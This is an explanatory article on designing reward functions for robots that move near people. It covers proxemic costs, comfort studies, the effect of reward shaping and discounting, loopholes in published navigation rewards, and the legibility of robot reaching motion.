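# Reward functions for robots that work near people

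## What a robot's reward function is and why speed alone is not enough

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what a robot does. Many robots plan or learn by making that number as large as they can, because engineers often find it easier to score good motion than to specify it. Such a robot optimises only what the score counts. If the score counts only how fast the job gets done, the robot's motion can hurt or startle people nearby, or leave them unsure what it will do next.

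Social robot navigation, the study of how robots should move through spaces that people use, addresses this problem, though its researchers have not agreed on what "social" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino et al., 2023) proposes that a socially navigating robot reaches its own goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it is no worse, and perhaps better, than it would be without the robot. Few people would object to this aim, but it is hard to turn into a number that a machine can compute.

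### States, features and weights

The *state* is the situation at one instant. For a wheeled delivery robot, it might include the position and speed of the robot and of every person its sensors detect. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as holding a pair of wheel speeds for a tenth of a second. Each action leads to a new state, and a *trajectory* is the whole motion over time, including positions and speeds. Two trajectories can therefore follow the same line on the floor but differ in speed. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Some robots plan a trajectory in advance and follow it, while others run a policy that engineers trained beforehand, but in both cases the reward function defines what counts as a good result.

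Designers seldom score a trajectory in one go. They choose some *features*, which are measurable properties of the motion such as its duration or its smallest distance to a person, and give each feature a *weight*, a number for how much it counts. The usual form is a weighted sum:

R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₙφₙ(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, φ₁ to φₙ are its features, Φ is the list of those features, and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. The dot product multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. Roboticists often flip the sign and minimize a *cost* instead, which is equivalent to maximizing the reward.

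The weights determine how much of one feature the robot will trade for another. If each second of delay subtracts 1 from the reward and each close pass subtracts 5, the robot will accept up to five seconds of delay to avoid one close pass. Only the ratios between the weights affect its choice, since doubling every weight does not change the ranking of trajectories. A linear reward can still include curves and thresholds, because each feature can be any function of the motion.

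A property that the designer leaves off the list has, in effect, a weight of zero, and the robot will give up nothing at all for it. This is how a speed-only reward goes wrong. Nobody tells the robot to crowd people. Distance to people simply does not appear in the sum, so a route that saves a tenth of a second by grazing somebody's elbow scores higher than one that does not. (Such a reward is a plain case of a proxy reward, the reward a designer wrote down as distinct from what the designer wants.)

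### Four demands on the same motion

People near a robot, and whoever runs it, want at least four things from its motion. *Task efficiency* is getting the job done with little time or energy. *Physical safety* is a low risk of injury. Francis and colleagues also include damage to surroundings and other robots, and motion that leads people to injure themselves, such as by jumping out of the way and falling. *Predictability* is how well the motion matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal expects. *Comfort* is how safe and at ease a person reports feeling, which can differ from the physical risk. Distance, speed, jittery steering and unexpected movements of the robot's head all affect comfort.

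It would be convenient if one of the four carried the others along with it. None does.

Safety, comfort, predictability and usefulness are separate properties, and a robot can have some without the others. A robot arm that swings towards a worker's face and always stops ten centimetres short is as safe as its brakes are reliable, but it makes the worker miserable. If a heavy cart speeds past a hand's breadth behind somebody wearing headphones, she feels at ease because she doesn't notice it, though half a step back would put her in hospital. A floor-cleaning machine that follows the same line at the same hour every night is highly predictable, but it will still hit a person who has fallen across the line if it does not stop. A robot that keeps three metres from everyone but changes direction at random is unlikely to hit anyone, yet people cannot plan a walk around it. A robot that stays in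 its charging dock is safe, predictable and comfortable to be near, but it does no useful work.

The four demands do affect each other. *Towards a Unified Planner For Socially-Aware Navigation* (2018) links people's comfort and safety partly to whether they can tell what the robot is doing and predict where it will go, and Francis and colleagues likewise expect clearer motion to be safer in some cases. But these links are only tendencies, and they don't hold in the cases above, so a designer who wants to meet all four demands has to check each one separately.

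Questionnaires given to people after they meet a robot partly reflect this. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022) has participants rate statements on a five-level scale after each encounter. One statement is about near-collision and another is about whether it was clear what the robot wanted to do, so a participant can rate a robot well on one and badly on the other. But another statement is about whether the robot kept a "safe and comfortable distance", and a low rating on it could mean either that the person feared injury or that they merely disliked the closeness.

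*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies and found that most focus on physical safety, while fewer address social and ethical matters such as trust and whether people feel safe.

The natural response is to add terms to the reward function. Francis and colleagues describe seven principles of social navigation, including safety, comfort and legibility (how easily others can infer the robot's goal), as objectives for the robot to optimise alongside its main one. Their eighth principle, context, determines how much weight each of the others gets at a given moment. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the same approach but adds only one reward to the ordinary task reward. This second reward is learned from people's preferences between trajectories and their reasons for them,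 and is meant to cover safety, smoothness and predictability.

### A corridor with two routes

A small example shows the effect of adding a term to the reward function. A delivery robot has two routes down a corridor past one person. Route A takes 10 seconds and passes 0.4 metres from the person. Route B takes 11 seconds and passes 1.0 metre away.

Let d be the smallest distance to the person, in metres, and define

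intrusion = max(0, 1 − d/1.2)

cost = time + w × intrusion

Intrusion is 1 at contact, falls steadily to 0 at 1.2 metres, and stays at 0 beyond that. The 1.2-metre limit comes from proxemics, the study of the space people keep around their bodies. Francis and colleagues use 0.45 metres for "intimate" distance and 1.2 metres for "personal" distance, though they call the field controversial. Route A therefore enters the person's intimate space, and route B enters only the outer part of their personal space. The weight w is the number of seconds of delay that counts as much as one unit of intrusion.

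For route A the intrusion is 1 − 0.4/1.2 = 2/3. For route B it is 1 − 1.0/1.2 = 1/6. The costs are

cost of A = 10 + (2/3)w

cost of B = 11 + (1/6)w

A speed-only robot has w = 0, so its totals are 10 for route A and 11 for route B, and it takes route A. Route B has the lower total when 11 + (1/6)w < 10 + (2/3)w, which simplifies to w > 2.

| w | Cost of A | Cost of B | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
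| 0 | 10.00 | 11.00 | A |
| 1 | 10.67 | 11.17 | A |
| 2 | 11.33 | 11.33 | either |
| 4 | 12.67 | 11.67 | B |

So a robot can have a term for personal space in its reward and still brush past people exactly as a speed-only robot would. At w = 1, the robot computes the term correctly, but the term doesn't affect its behavior.

The choice of feature matters as much as the weight. Suppose the designer had changed only the distance used to measure intrusion, from 1.2 metres to the intimate distance of 0.45 metres. Route B's intrusion would drop to zero and route A's to 1 − 0.4/0.45 = 1/9, so the robot would take the longer route only if w exceeded 9. Both versions also leave out things that might well matter to the person, such as how fast the robot passes, how long it stays close, and whether it comes from behind.

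### People as noisy choosers

Nobody can read w off a person directly. What a designer can observe is people's choices: which route they would send the robot along, which of two motions they prefer, how they themselves walk past a colleague. To get from choices to weights, the designer needs an assumption about how the two are connected, and the most common one is the *noisily rational model*. It says that a person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), so that better options are likelier but not certain. For two options,

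P(B) = exp(β × R(B)) / [exp(β × R(A)) + exp(β × R(B))]

The nonnegative number β measures how closely a person's choices follow the reward. At β = 0, the reward has no influence, and the person is equally likely to pick either option. As β grows, the person becomes more likely to pick the better option, and in the limit always picks it.

Suppose a nurse's true weight in the corridor is w = 4. Reward is the negative of cost, so route B's reward is higher than route A's by 1. She would choose B about 62% of the time with β = 0.5, 73% with β = 1, and 95% with β = 3. The formula uses only the difference in reward between the routes, so in this model mistakes are most likely when that difference is small. If her weight were 2, the routes would have equal reward and she would choose each half the time, whatever her β.

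The robot has to work in the other direction and infer w from people's choices, which is difficult when β is also unknown. The formula multiplies the gap between the routes, w/2 − 1, by β, so different pairs of w and β can predict the same choices. If nurses choose route B 73% of the time, w = 4 with β = 1, w = 3 with β = 2, and w = 6 with β = 0.5 all fit equally well. A researcher cannot tell from choices between these two routes alone whether a person is careful with a mild dislike of intrusion or careless with a strong one. The researcher has to either assume a value for β or collect choices between other routes, with different times and distances, to estimate w and β separately.

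The model also assumes that a person's errors are random, scattering their choices around their true preference. If a person consistently errs in one direction, for example by always overestimating the robot's width, the model will treat that error as a preference.

### What changes when the machine has a body

A badly designed reward function can lead a robot to break someone's wrist, whereas in software that ranks films it might waste an evening. Correcting the robot's reward later does not undo the injury. The risk is present during learning as well as daily use, because a robot that learns purely by trial and error has to collide with things before it learns to avoid them. Because a single mistake can cause lasting harm, a good average is also weak assurance of safety. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a machine that acts as intended 99% of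 the time. At 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 mistakes, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

A supervisor has too little time to step in and weigh up routes. A robot rolling at 1 metre per second towards a person who is walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second closes a gap of 1.2 metres in half a second. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand how the robot should trade delay against closeness to people.

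The corridor example also left out people's reactions to the robot. Suppose the person sees the robot coming down route A and steps back, widening the gap to 0.8 metres. Intrusion falls to 1/3, and at w = 4 the cost of route A falls to 11.33, below route B's 11.67. A robot that correctly predicts the step back will now take route A and be rewarded for space that the person made by getting out of its way. Reactions can also go badly. Francis and colleagues mention the familiar case of two pedestrians who dodge to the same side, which can also happen with a robot and a person.

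Finally, many of the people a robot affects never asked it for anything. At the end of August 2026, a woman running in Chicago filmed a cluster of delivery robots from the company Coco blocking the sidewalk. According to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), the company apologised and said that several robots had rerouted simultaneously while leaving their station. The report mentions no injury. The runner was a *bystander*, a person near the robot who neither commands it nor trains it, and she had no way to tell the robots how much she valued a clear path.

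It is hard to say how many people are in her position, because the industry counts robots and not the people around them. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (International Federation of Robotics, September 2026) reports that 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025 and forecasts 655,000 new installations for 2026, but it does not separate robots that work beside people from robots behind fences. Figures for other kinds of robots give a better idea. Manufacturers shipped nearly 58,000 collaborative robots, which are built to share a workspace with people, in 2025, according to *Collaborative robots shipments will more than double by 2030* (Interact Analysis, 2026). *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026) puts 2025 sales of professional service robots at almost 250,000, including 117,500 for transport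 and logistics, and sales of consumer robots, mostly household machines, at 34.2 million. These totals cover only the 238 suppliers in the federation's sample. Humanoids are fewer, but their numbers are growing fast. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 shipments for 2026, up from some 2,500 in 2024. However, Marco Wang, writing on Interact Analysis' humanoid report, notes that only about a tenth of the more than 20,000 units produced in 2025 went into real-world use. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 1,528,823 driverless rides by the robotaxi company Waymo in California in September 2026, and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) reports that the company had roughly 4,000 cars in October.

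All of these machines face the corridor problem, but no single value of w will suit them all. Francis and colleagues suggest that a delivery robot should keep further from people than a robot that guides them, and that a hospital robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor can be less polite than either. Even a bigger w may not always be enough. Intrusion in the corridor formula never exceeds 1, so the penalty for a route that touches the person is at most w seconds more than for one that keeps well clear, and a large enough saving in time will outweigh it. This leaves open where the weight and the features should come from, and whether safety should be a term in the sum or a separate limit that the robot must meet whatever reward it gives up.

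## Writing comfort into the reward from measurements of people

Researchers can get the weights and features by measuring people's comfort. They drive a robot past people at different distances and speeds, ask how comfortable each pass felt, and write the pattern into the reward as a formula. This is useful because other people can check the formula. An engineer can read each term, an auditor can work out how many seconds of delay the robot will accept for a given amount of space, and a psychologist who doubts a threshold can test it on new volunteers. A reward stored in the parameters of a neural network is much harder to inspect.

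### From distance zones to cost maps

The oldest measurements are of people near other people. The distance zones in the corridor example go back to Edward Hall's *The Hidden Dimension* (1966). *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2022) summarises his scheme, in which each zone suits a different kind of contact, from whispering and embracing in the closest to ordinary conversation further out, and the distances vary between cultures. Hall drew the zones as circles, but later researchers found egg-shaped, elliptical and lopsided ones.

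Roboticists turned the zones into *cost maps*. A cost map is a grid laid over the floor in which each cell holds a number that rises near a person, so a planner that minimizes the total cost of its route will go around people without a special rule for them. One system, the Human-Aware Motion Planner, also raised the cost behind a person's back and at spots where the robot would emerge from behind a wall, because a robot appearing in either place can startle people. These methods are based on how humans interact with each other, and Neggers and colleagues caution that it is still unclear whether the same rules hold for robots.

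### A reward built from the zones

In *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026) apply the cost map to robots that learn by trial and error in simulation. They compute the reward in four steps.

The first step puts a field around each person. At distance d from the person, its height is

φ(d) = Σₖ Aₖ exp(−(d − μₖ)² / 2σₖ²)

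with one bell-shaped bump for each of Hall's four zones. The centre μ of a bump is the typical radius of the zone, σ is its spread, and A is its importance.

| Zone | μ (m) | σ (m) | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Personal | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Social | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Public | 2.60 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The second step adds up the fields of everyone the robot can detect and sets the map M to 1 − e^(−sum), which keeps M below 1 however dense the crowd is. For one person alone, M is about 0.46 where the person stands, 0.36 at 0.4 metres away and 0.19 at 1.0 metre.

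Next comes a bell-shaped kernel centred on the robot, which gives nearby floor more weight than distant floor. The weighted average of M over everything within the robot's 5-metre range is the intrusion cost C_t at time step t. The last step turns the change in that cost into a reward:

r_t = −λ(C_t − C_{t−1}), with λ = 15

The robot loses reward when it moves into people's space and gains reward when it moves out. It also gets 1 for every metre of progress towards its goal, 10 for arriving, and −10 for a collision.

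The kernel's spread is 5/1.5, or about 3.3 metres, so floor at the edge of the robot's view counts about a third as much as the floor under its wheels. With a single person in view, C_t is only a few per cent lower when the robot is 1.0 metre from that person than when it is 0.4 metres away. C_t therefore depends much more on how crowded the area is than on how close the robot comes to anyone.

Soualhi and colleagues added the reward to two existing navigation networks, AttnGraph and MultiSoc, and compared it with no social term and with two earlier hand-written terms, one based on distance and one on relative velocity. Fifteen simulated pedestrians shared the space. These are the averages in the corridor scenario, over three training runs:

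| Network | Social term | Runs that reached the goal | Smallest distance (m) | Time within 0.45 m | Travel time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGraph | none | 72% | 0.16 | 10.9% | 13.4 |
| AttnGraph | distance | 67% | 0.34 | 7.9% | 13.5 |
| AttnGraph | velocity | 59% | 0.35 | 6.6% | 12.8 |
| AttnGraph | proxemic | 74% | 0.67 | 5.5% | 14.4 |
| MultiSoc | none | 60% | 0.19 | 10.1% | 12.4 |
| MultiSoc | distance | 66% | 0.35 | 8.7% | 12.6 |
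| MultiSoc | velocity | 77% | 0.61 | 8.8% | 15.1 |
| MultiSoc | proxemic | 80% | 0.71 | 8.2% | 14.5 |

With the proxemic term, the robot gave people the most room without reducing the number of successful runs. There were similar but smaller gains in a second scenario, where people cross a circle. However, the distances and times near people come only from runs in which the robot reached its goal, and about a fifth of corridor runs with the proxemic term still ended in a collision. The pedestrians were also software agents that follow a collision-avoidance rule, so the experiment did not measure human comfort.

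In one of the ablations, extra runs in which the researchers changed one part of the method at a time, a round field did better than a field aligned with each pedestrian's direction of walking. The researchers attribute this to the smoother signal that a round field gives the learner. They may be right, but simulated pedestrians don't feel uncomfortable when a robot is behind them, so the result doesn't establish which field suits people, even if it shows which is easier to learn from.

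### Most of the penalty cancels

There is something odd about rewarding the change in a cost. Add the proxemic rewards over a run of T steps, and each intermediate C_t appears twice, once with a minus sign when the robot arrives at it and once with a plus sign when it leaves:

−λ[(C₁ − C₀) + (C₂ − C₁) + … + (C_T − C_{T−1})] = λ(C₀ − C_T)

Such a sum *telescopes*, meaning that the intermediate values cancel and only the first and last remain. In the corridor example, suppose the designer replaced the intrusion term with one that penalises each rise in intrusion and rewards each fall. Routes A and B both begin and end with nobody near, so the term would add up to zero on both. The robot would therefore take route A and brush past the person, whatever the term's weight.

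What rescues the reward of Soualhi and colleagues is discounting. Learning algorithms usually multiply a reward that lies k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so that sooner counts for more than later. The reward then splits into two parts:

−λ(C_t − C_{t−1}) = −λ(γC_t − C_{t−1}) − λ(1 − γ)C_t

In the discounted sum, the first part on the right telescopes exactly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that adding such a difference leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever function of the state the designer uses. The second part does not cancel and remains as a penalty of λ(1 − γ)C_t at every step.

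The study used γ = 0.99, so the penalty is 15 × 0.01 × C_t, or 0.15·C_t per step. Treating λ = 15 as the penalty per unit of intrusion would overstate it by a factor of 100. The progress reward also telescopes, leaving a penalty of 0.01 per step for each metre left to travel. One unit of C_t therefore carries the same penalty as 15 metres of remaining distance.

Another remnant comes from the last step of a run, which carries only the reward for arriving or colliding, so the robot never recovers the intrusion penalty it had built up just before. If C_t is 0.2 when the robot reaches its goal, it loses 3 points, before discounting, and gets 10 for arriving. This gives the robot a reason to arrive when few people are nearby, which is different from giving them room along the way.

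The ablations fit this account. Raising λ made the robot keep larger distances, and at high values it reached its goal less often. A term that cancelled completely would leave the best policy the same at every λ, but both remnants grow in proportion to λ. The robot's early learning could also explain these results. Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner given a telescoping reward makes the same updates as one that starts with different initial estimates of how good each action is. Those initial estimates might still affect a robot that stops training after ten million steps. The study varied λ, the crowd, the field of view and the shape of the field, but it kept γ fixed, so its results cannot separate the two explanations. Training one robot on a plain penalty of 0.15·C_t and another on the exactly telescoping part would separate them.

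Other designers penalize closeness directly. In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026) subtract 0.15 × max(0, 1 − d/0.5) from the reward for each pedestrian at every step, and more if the robot is moving fast. This is the intrusion term from the corridor with a limit of 0.5 metres instead of 1.2. The penalty accumulates rather than telescoping, so a robot that stays close for twice as long loses twice as much.

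### What people report in a hallway

Both rewards treat distance as the main thing that disturbs people. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) tested distance against five other measures. Thirty-two volunteers aged 23 to 41 each walked five times towards a wheeled robot in a hallway 3.2 metres wide. The robot moved at 1.4 metres per second, a normal walking pace, for half of them and at 2.8 metres per second for the other half. An operator steered it by remote control, though the volunteers believed it drove itself. The volunteers rated their comfort from 1 to 5.

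Average comfort was 4.04 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher. The researchers then calculated how strongly each measure was related to the comfort ratings. They used distance correlation, which is 0 for unrelated quantities and 1 for a perfect relationship, and which also detects curved relationships.

| Measure | Distance correlation | p |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest projected time to collision | 0.269 | 0.002 |
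| Smallest distance | 0.219 | < 0.011 |
| Robot speed | 0.214 | < 0.001 |
| Distance at the smallest time to collision | 0.196 | 0.033 |
| Sideways distance when passing | 0.167 | 0.132 |
| Sharpest curve in the robot's path | 0.107 | 0.732 |

Projected time to collision is how long the robot and the person would take to collide if both kept their present course and speed. Its correlation was slightly stronger than that of distance, but none of the six correlations is strong. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) also identifies time to collision, smoothness of motion and a measure of minimum distance as driving factors, and concludes that distance is not the dominant one.

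Jafari and colleagues then built a predictor that a path planner could use. They sorted each measure into bands, gave each band 0, 1 or 2 points by looking at the plots, and called an encounter comfortable if the points came to 4 or more. They counted a rating of 4 or 5 as true comfort. The odds that a person was comfortable were 3.67 times as high when the prediction was positive as when it was negative. Distance alone, with a cut-off at 1 metre, gave an odds ratio of 2.28.

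Of 145 encounters, people found 95 comfortable and 50 uncomfortable. The predictor was right 96 times (66.2%), only one more than if it had answered "comfortable" every time (65.5%). The composite score sorts encounters better than chance, which is useful for ranking routes, but it classed 18 of the 50 uncomfortable encounters as comfortable. The test was also easy, because the researchers scored the predictor on the same data they had used to set the points. They acknowledge this, along with the small and mostly male group, the volunteers' favourable attitude to robots, the use of only two speeds, and a human driver whose steering may differ from a robot's.

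Neggers and colleagues found a much clearer role for distance. In their first experiment, 32 people walked along a taped line while Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels, rolled past at 0.35 metres per second, with between 50 and 130 centimetres from centre to centre. Comfort on a 7-point scale rose from 4.12 at 50 centimetres to 6.65 at 110, and beyond 90 centimetres an extra 10 made no significant difference. The curve that fits is an upside-down bell:

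comfort = 1 + a₀(1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²))

with a₀ = 5.71 and σ around 40 centimetres, depending on whether the robot came closer or moved further away from one trial to the next. In a second experiment with an industrial robot, comfort fell as speed rose from 0.35 to 1.7 metres per second, and being overtaken (4.55) felt worse than being passed head-on (5.51).

Distance affects comfort when nothing else changes but explains only a little of what people report in a free encounter, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Neggers and colleagues fixed the distance and had each person rate many distances, which removed most of the effect of differences between people. In the Taiwanese hallway, the walker and operator both moved freely, and distance varied along with everything else. Ratings also depend on how each pass compares with the one before. With Pepper, people gave an average rating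 of 6.19 when each pass was wider than the last and 5.64 when each was narrower, although the distances were the same.

On the measured curve, route A's gap of 0.4 metres in the corridor corresponds to a rating slightly above 6 out of 7, since a distance of 80 centimetres between centres left a gap of about 36 centimetres between Pepper and the person. Route B would get about 6.7, close to the top of the curve. Hall's zones put route A inside intimate space, yet people who met a slow robot at that distance were mostly fine with it. They might well not be at 1.7 metres per second. A designer who copies the 0.45-metre limit into a reward without checking the robot's speed, or whether the limit is a gap or a distance between centres, can easily misplace the penalty. According to *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation* (2024), a review of social navigation, an open-source package already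 uses an approximation of these curves to judge a robot's passing speed.

### The robot's time and the team's time

So far, keeping people comfortable seems to make the robot take longer. In the simulations of Soualhi and colleagues, journeys were 4 to 17% longer with the proxemic term than with no social term. However, work with robots that share a task with a person suggests that the robot's own time is the wrong time to measure.

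Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people do a joint task with a robot that took the shortest path and with one that planned its motion around them. With the second robot, people finished the task 5.57% faster. They and the robot moved at the same time 19.9% more, the robot stood idle 17.3% less, and the average distance between them was 15.1% larger. People also reported feeling safer and more comfortable. The team was faster even though the robot gave up the shortest path, most likely because each spent less time waiting for the other to get out of the way. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, warn that motion planned only to reach a goal works well when the robot is alone but doesn't account for a partner who is trying to coordinate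 with it.

Later planners include waiting time in the cost function. Industrial safety rules make a robot arm slow down or stop when a worker comes near, so a short path close to the worker can take longer than a detour. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes a planner that accounts for these expected slowdowns and changes the path as the person moves. It reports a best-case efficiency gain of 60% over standard approaches.

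The same arithmetic works in the corridor. If the person has to stop for two seconds to let the robot through on route A, the encounter takes 12 seconds of their combined time, compared with 11 on route B. A robot whose reward counted both its own time and the person's would choose route B even without a comfort term. However, people who run delivery robots don't pay for pedestrians' lost time, so they lack the financial reason a factory owner has to count a worker's.

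Comfort can trade off against goals other than time. In *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer*, Belkhale, Gordon and colleagues (2021) studied the tradeoff for an arm that feeds people who cannot feed themselves, defining efficiency as the share of the food that ends up in the mouth in one bite. Their comfort cost adapts the idea of personal space to a face. A cone opens outwards from the mouth, tilted downwards, and the cost rises as the arm or fork leaves the cone. It rises faster above the mouth, where the arm blocks the person's view, than below it.

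In simulations with more than 500 starting positions for the food, the most comfortable paths gave poor bites and the most efficient ones came close to the face. The researchers chose weights at the bend of the trade-off curve, where discomfort and inefficiency are both low. Six people then ate carrots from the robot under four methods. They ranked the combined method above comfort alone and above efficiency alone, and both differences were statistically significant. People tended to lean back when the fork came from above and lean in when it came from below, which supports the shape of the cone. But none of the six had a disability, so the study is weak evidence about people with disabilities, whom the arm is for.

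*In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) points out that the earlier comfort cost covers only the approach to the lips, and it adds separate controllers for entering and leaving the mouth.

### Weights that travel badly

Someone chose each of these numbers for one robot in one setting, and they may be wrong elsewhere. Soualhi and colleagues found good evidence of this when they ran the two rival social terms with their published settings. In five of eight comparisons, the robot reached its goal less often than with no social term, although some of the gaps are small relative to the variation between training runs. Kabir and Mysorewala (2025), in *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots*, a survey of more than 100 learning-based systems, list the lack of standard social metrics and the difficulty of moving from simulation to real robots among the field's main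 problems. A single curve also averages over differences between people.

Outsiders can find the faults in a written reward, and the one by Vaglio and colleagues is a good example to examine because they publish nearly every number. A robot that runs into a pedestrian in front of it loses 50 points. If the robot is nearly stationary, or the pedestrian is outside a 90-degree sector ahead, the collision counts as "passive" and the robot loses only 3.5. It loses 9 for running out of time, so a moving robot that hits someone with its side loses less than one that runs out of time. The researchers argue that the robot is not wholly to blame for passive collisions, which is reasonable when a person walks into a stationary robot but less so when a moving robot hits someone with its side.

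Another term rewards the robot for stopping when someone is within 1.5 metres ahead. If it halts 0.75 metres from a person who is standing still, it gains 0.05 per step for yielding and loses 0.02 for the passing of time. Over a full 500-step episode, it gains a net 15 points before discounting, more than the 9 it loses for never arriving. The bonus for reaching the goal may well be enough to keep the robot from learning to stay there, and the trained robot did move smoothly among people in real indoor trials. Still, a reader can find the loophole with simple arithmetic before anyone builds the robot, and a designer can close it by changing one line.

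Researchers have tried to make such reading systematic. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) sets out eight sanity checks for reward functions, applies them to 19 publications on self-driving, and finds several recurring faults. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other general method for validating driving rewards, but it judges one of the eight checks, whether a reward accidentally encourages unwanted behaviour, impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving. A person can do this check for a corridor with two routes, but in city traffic the reward's terms interact in too many situations to work through by hand.

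## Rewarding motion that people can predict and read

A comfort formula scores the robot's position and speed, but not how a person interprets its motion. A pedestrian who can't tell which side a delivery robot will pass on may stop or dodge into its path, even in a corridor with plenty of room for both. Some roboticists therefore give the planner a model of what an observer would infer from each motion, and reward the robot more when that inference is correct.

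### Two inferences in opposite directions

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, from legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares this to the way people write a diary in their everyday handwriting but take more care over words that somebody else has to read.

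Predictability is the simpler of the two to compute. Psychologists have found that people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently, so the model represents the observer's expectations with a cost function C, such as path length. The most predictable motion toward a known goal is the one with the lowest C.

Legibility needs a probability for each possible goal. Suppose the observer has watched the robot's hand move from its start S to its current position Q. The noisily rational model, applied to whole trajectories, makes each trajectory to a goal G likely in proportion to exp(−β × cost). To find how likely this opening is if the goal is G, add up the likelihoods of all trajectories to G that begin this way, and divide by the total for all trajectories from S to G. Dragan and Srinivasa approximate each total by its cheapest path, which gives

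P(opening | G) ≈ exp(−β[C(opening) + V_G(Q)]) / exp(−β·V_G(S))

where V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G. (They fold β into the cost.) Bayes' rule multiplies this by P(G), the probability the observer gave to G beforehand. The opening costs the same whatever the goal, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1:

P(G | opening) ∝ P(G) × exp(β[V_G(S) − V_G(Q)])

The term in square brackets is the progress the hand has made towards G. If the goals seemed equally likely at the start, the observer in this model favours the goal the hand has made the most progress towards.

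The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal G* over the whole motion:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | motion up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

A typical weighting is f(t) = T − t, where T is the total duration. Certainty counts most at the start and not at all at the end, because the hand is already on the object by then.

### Two cups, and how far to bend

Put two cups 20 centimetres apart on a table, with the robot's hand 40 centimetres back from the midpoint between them. The robot wants the right-hand cup. Let the cost be path length, with β = 0.5 per centimetre, and let the observer start out undecided. Both cups are equally far from the start, so the formula becomes

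P(right) = 1 / [1 + exp(−0.5 × (d_left − d_right))]

where d_left and d_right are the remaining distances to the cups in centimetres. The table compares a straight reach with three that first swing out to a point 10 centimetres forward and some way to the right. All four take the same time at a constant speed.

| Reach | Path length (cm) | P(right) after a quarter of the motion |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 41 | 0.69 |
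| Through a point 10 cm to the right | 44 | 0.91 |
| Through a point 20 cm to the right | 54 | 0.96 |
| Through a point 40 cm to the right | 84 | 0.99 |

The straight reach is the most predictable, but for its first few centimetres it could almost as easily be a reach for the left cup. Adding three centimetres of bend removes most of the doubt about which cup the robot is reaching for.

The model breaks down in the last row. A hand that travels twice the necessary distance, far out to one side, would make most people wonder whether the arm was faulty, yet the model's observer is 99% sure of the goal. This is because the cost of the opening cancelled in the derivation, so the observer ignores how wasteful the detour is, and because the list of goals has no entry for "neither cup". Dragan and Srinivasa prove that, with a cost based on squared speed, an optimiser can keep raising the legibility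 score by making the motion ever more unpredictable.

Their remedy is to maximise legibility only among trajectories with C(ξ) ≤ B, where B caps the cost. In the example, a cap of 50 centimetres would allow the gentle bend and rule out the two wider ones. The designer has to find B through tests with people, because nothing in the model indicates where its assumptions fail.

A legibility term can also make a robot less safe. When Dragan and Srinivasa added an obstacle to the scene, optimising for legibility pushed the path much closer to it than an observer would expect, because moving to that side distinguished the goals. A planner that treats a bystander as another obstacle could bring the robot unexpectedly close to that person.

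### What observers inferred

To test the model, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human, each reaching for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. On a score that combined speed with correctness, the legible reach averaged 6.75 and the direct, predictable one 5.73, against 2.5 for random guessing. Other participants imagined the reach they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. The predictable reach matched better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people what they expected of HERB, they got five different answers. One thought its big hand would knock over the other object, and another thought it could move only one joint at a time. The method depends on C, and these observers did not share one. The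 effects were also small, with the type of reach explaining about 2% of the variation in scores.

A second experiment, with 297 usable responses, varied the cap B from its minimum to 320. Legibility rose until B reached 40 and then levelled off. The researchers had expected it to fall at higher caps, but it didn't because most people who saw the widest bends stopped the video almost at once. The researchers therefore showed 90 more people exactly half of the motion. These viewers were more confident of the goal at B = 40 than at either extreme, and at 320 they were much more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither object.

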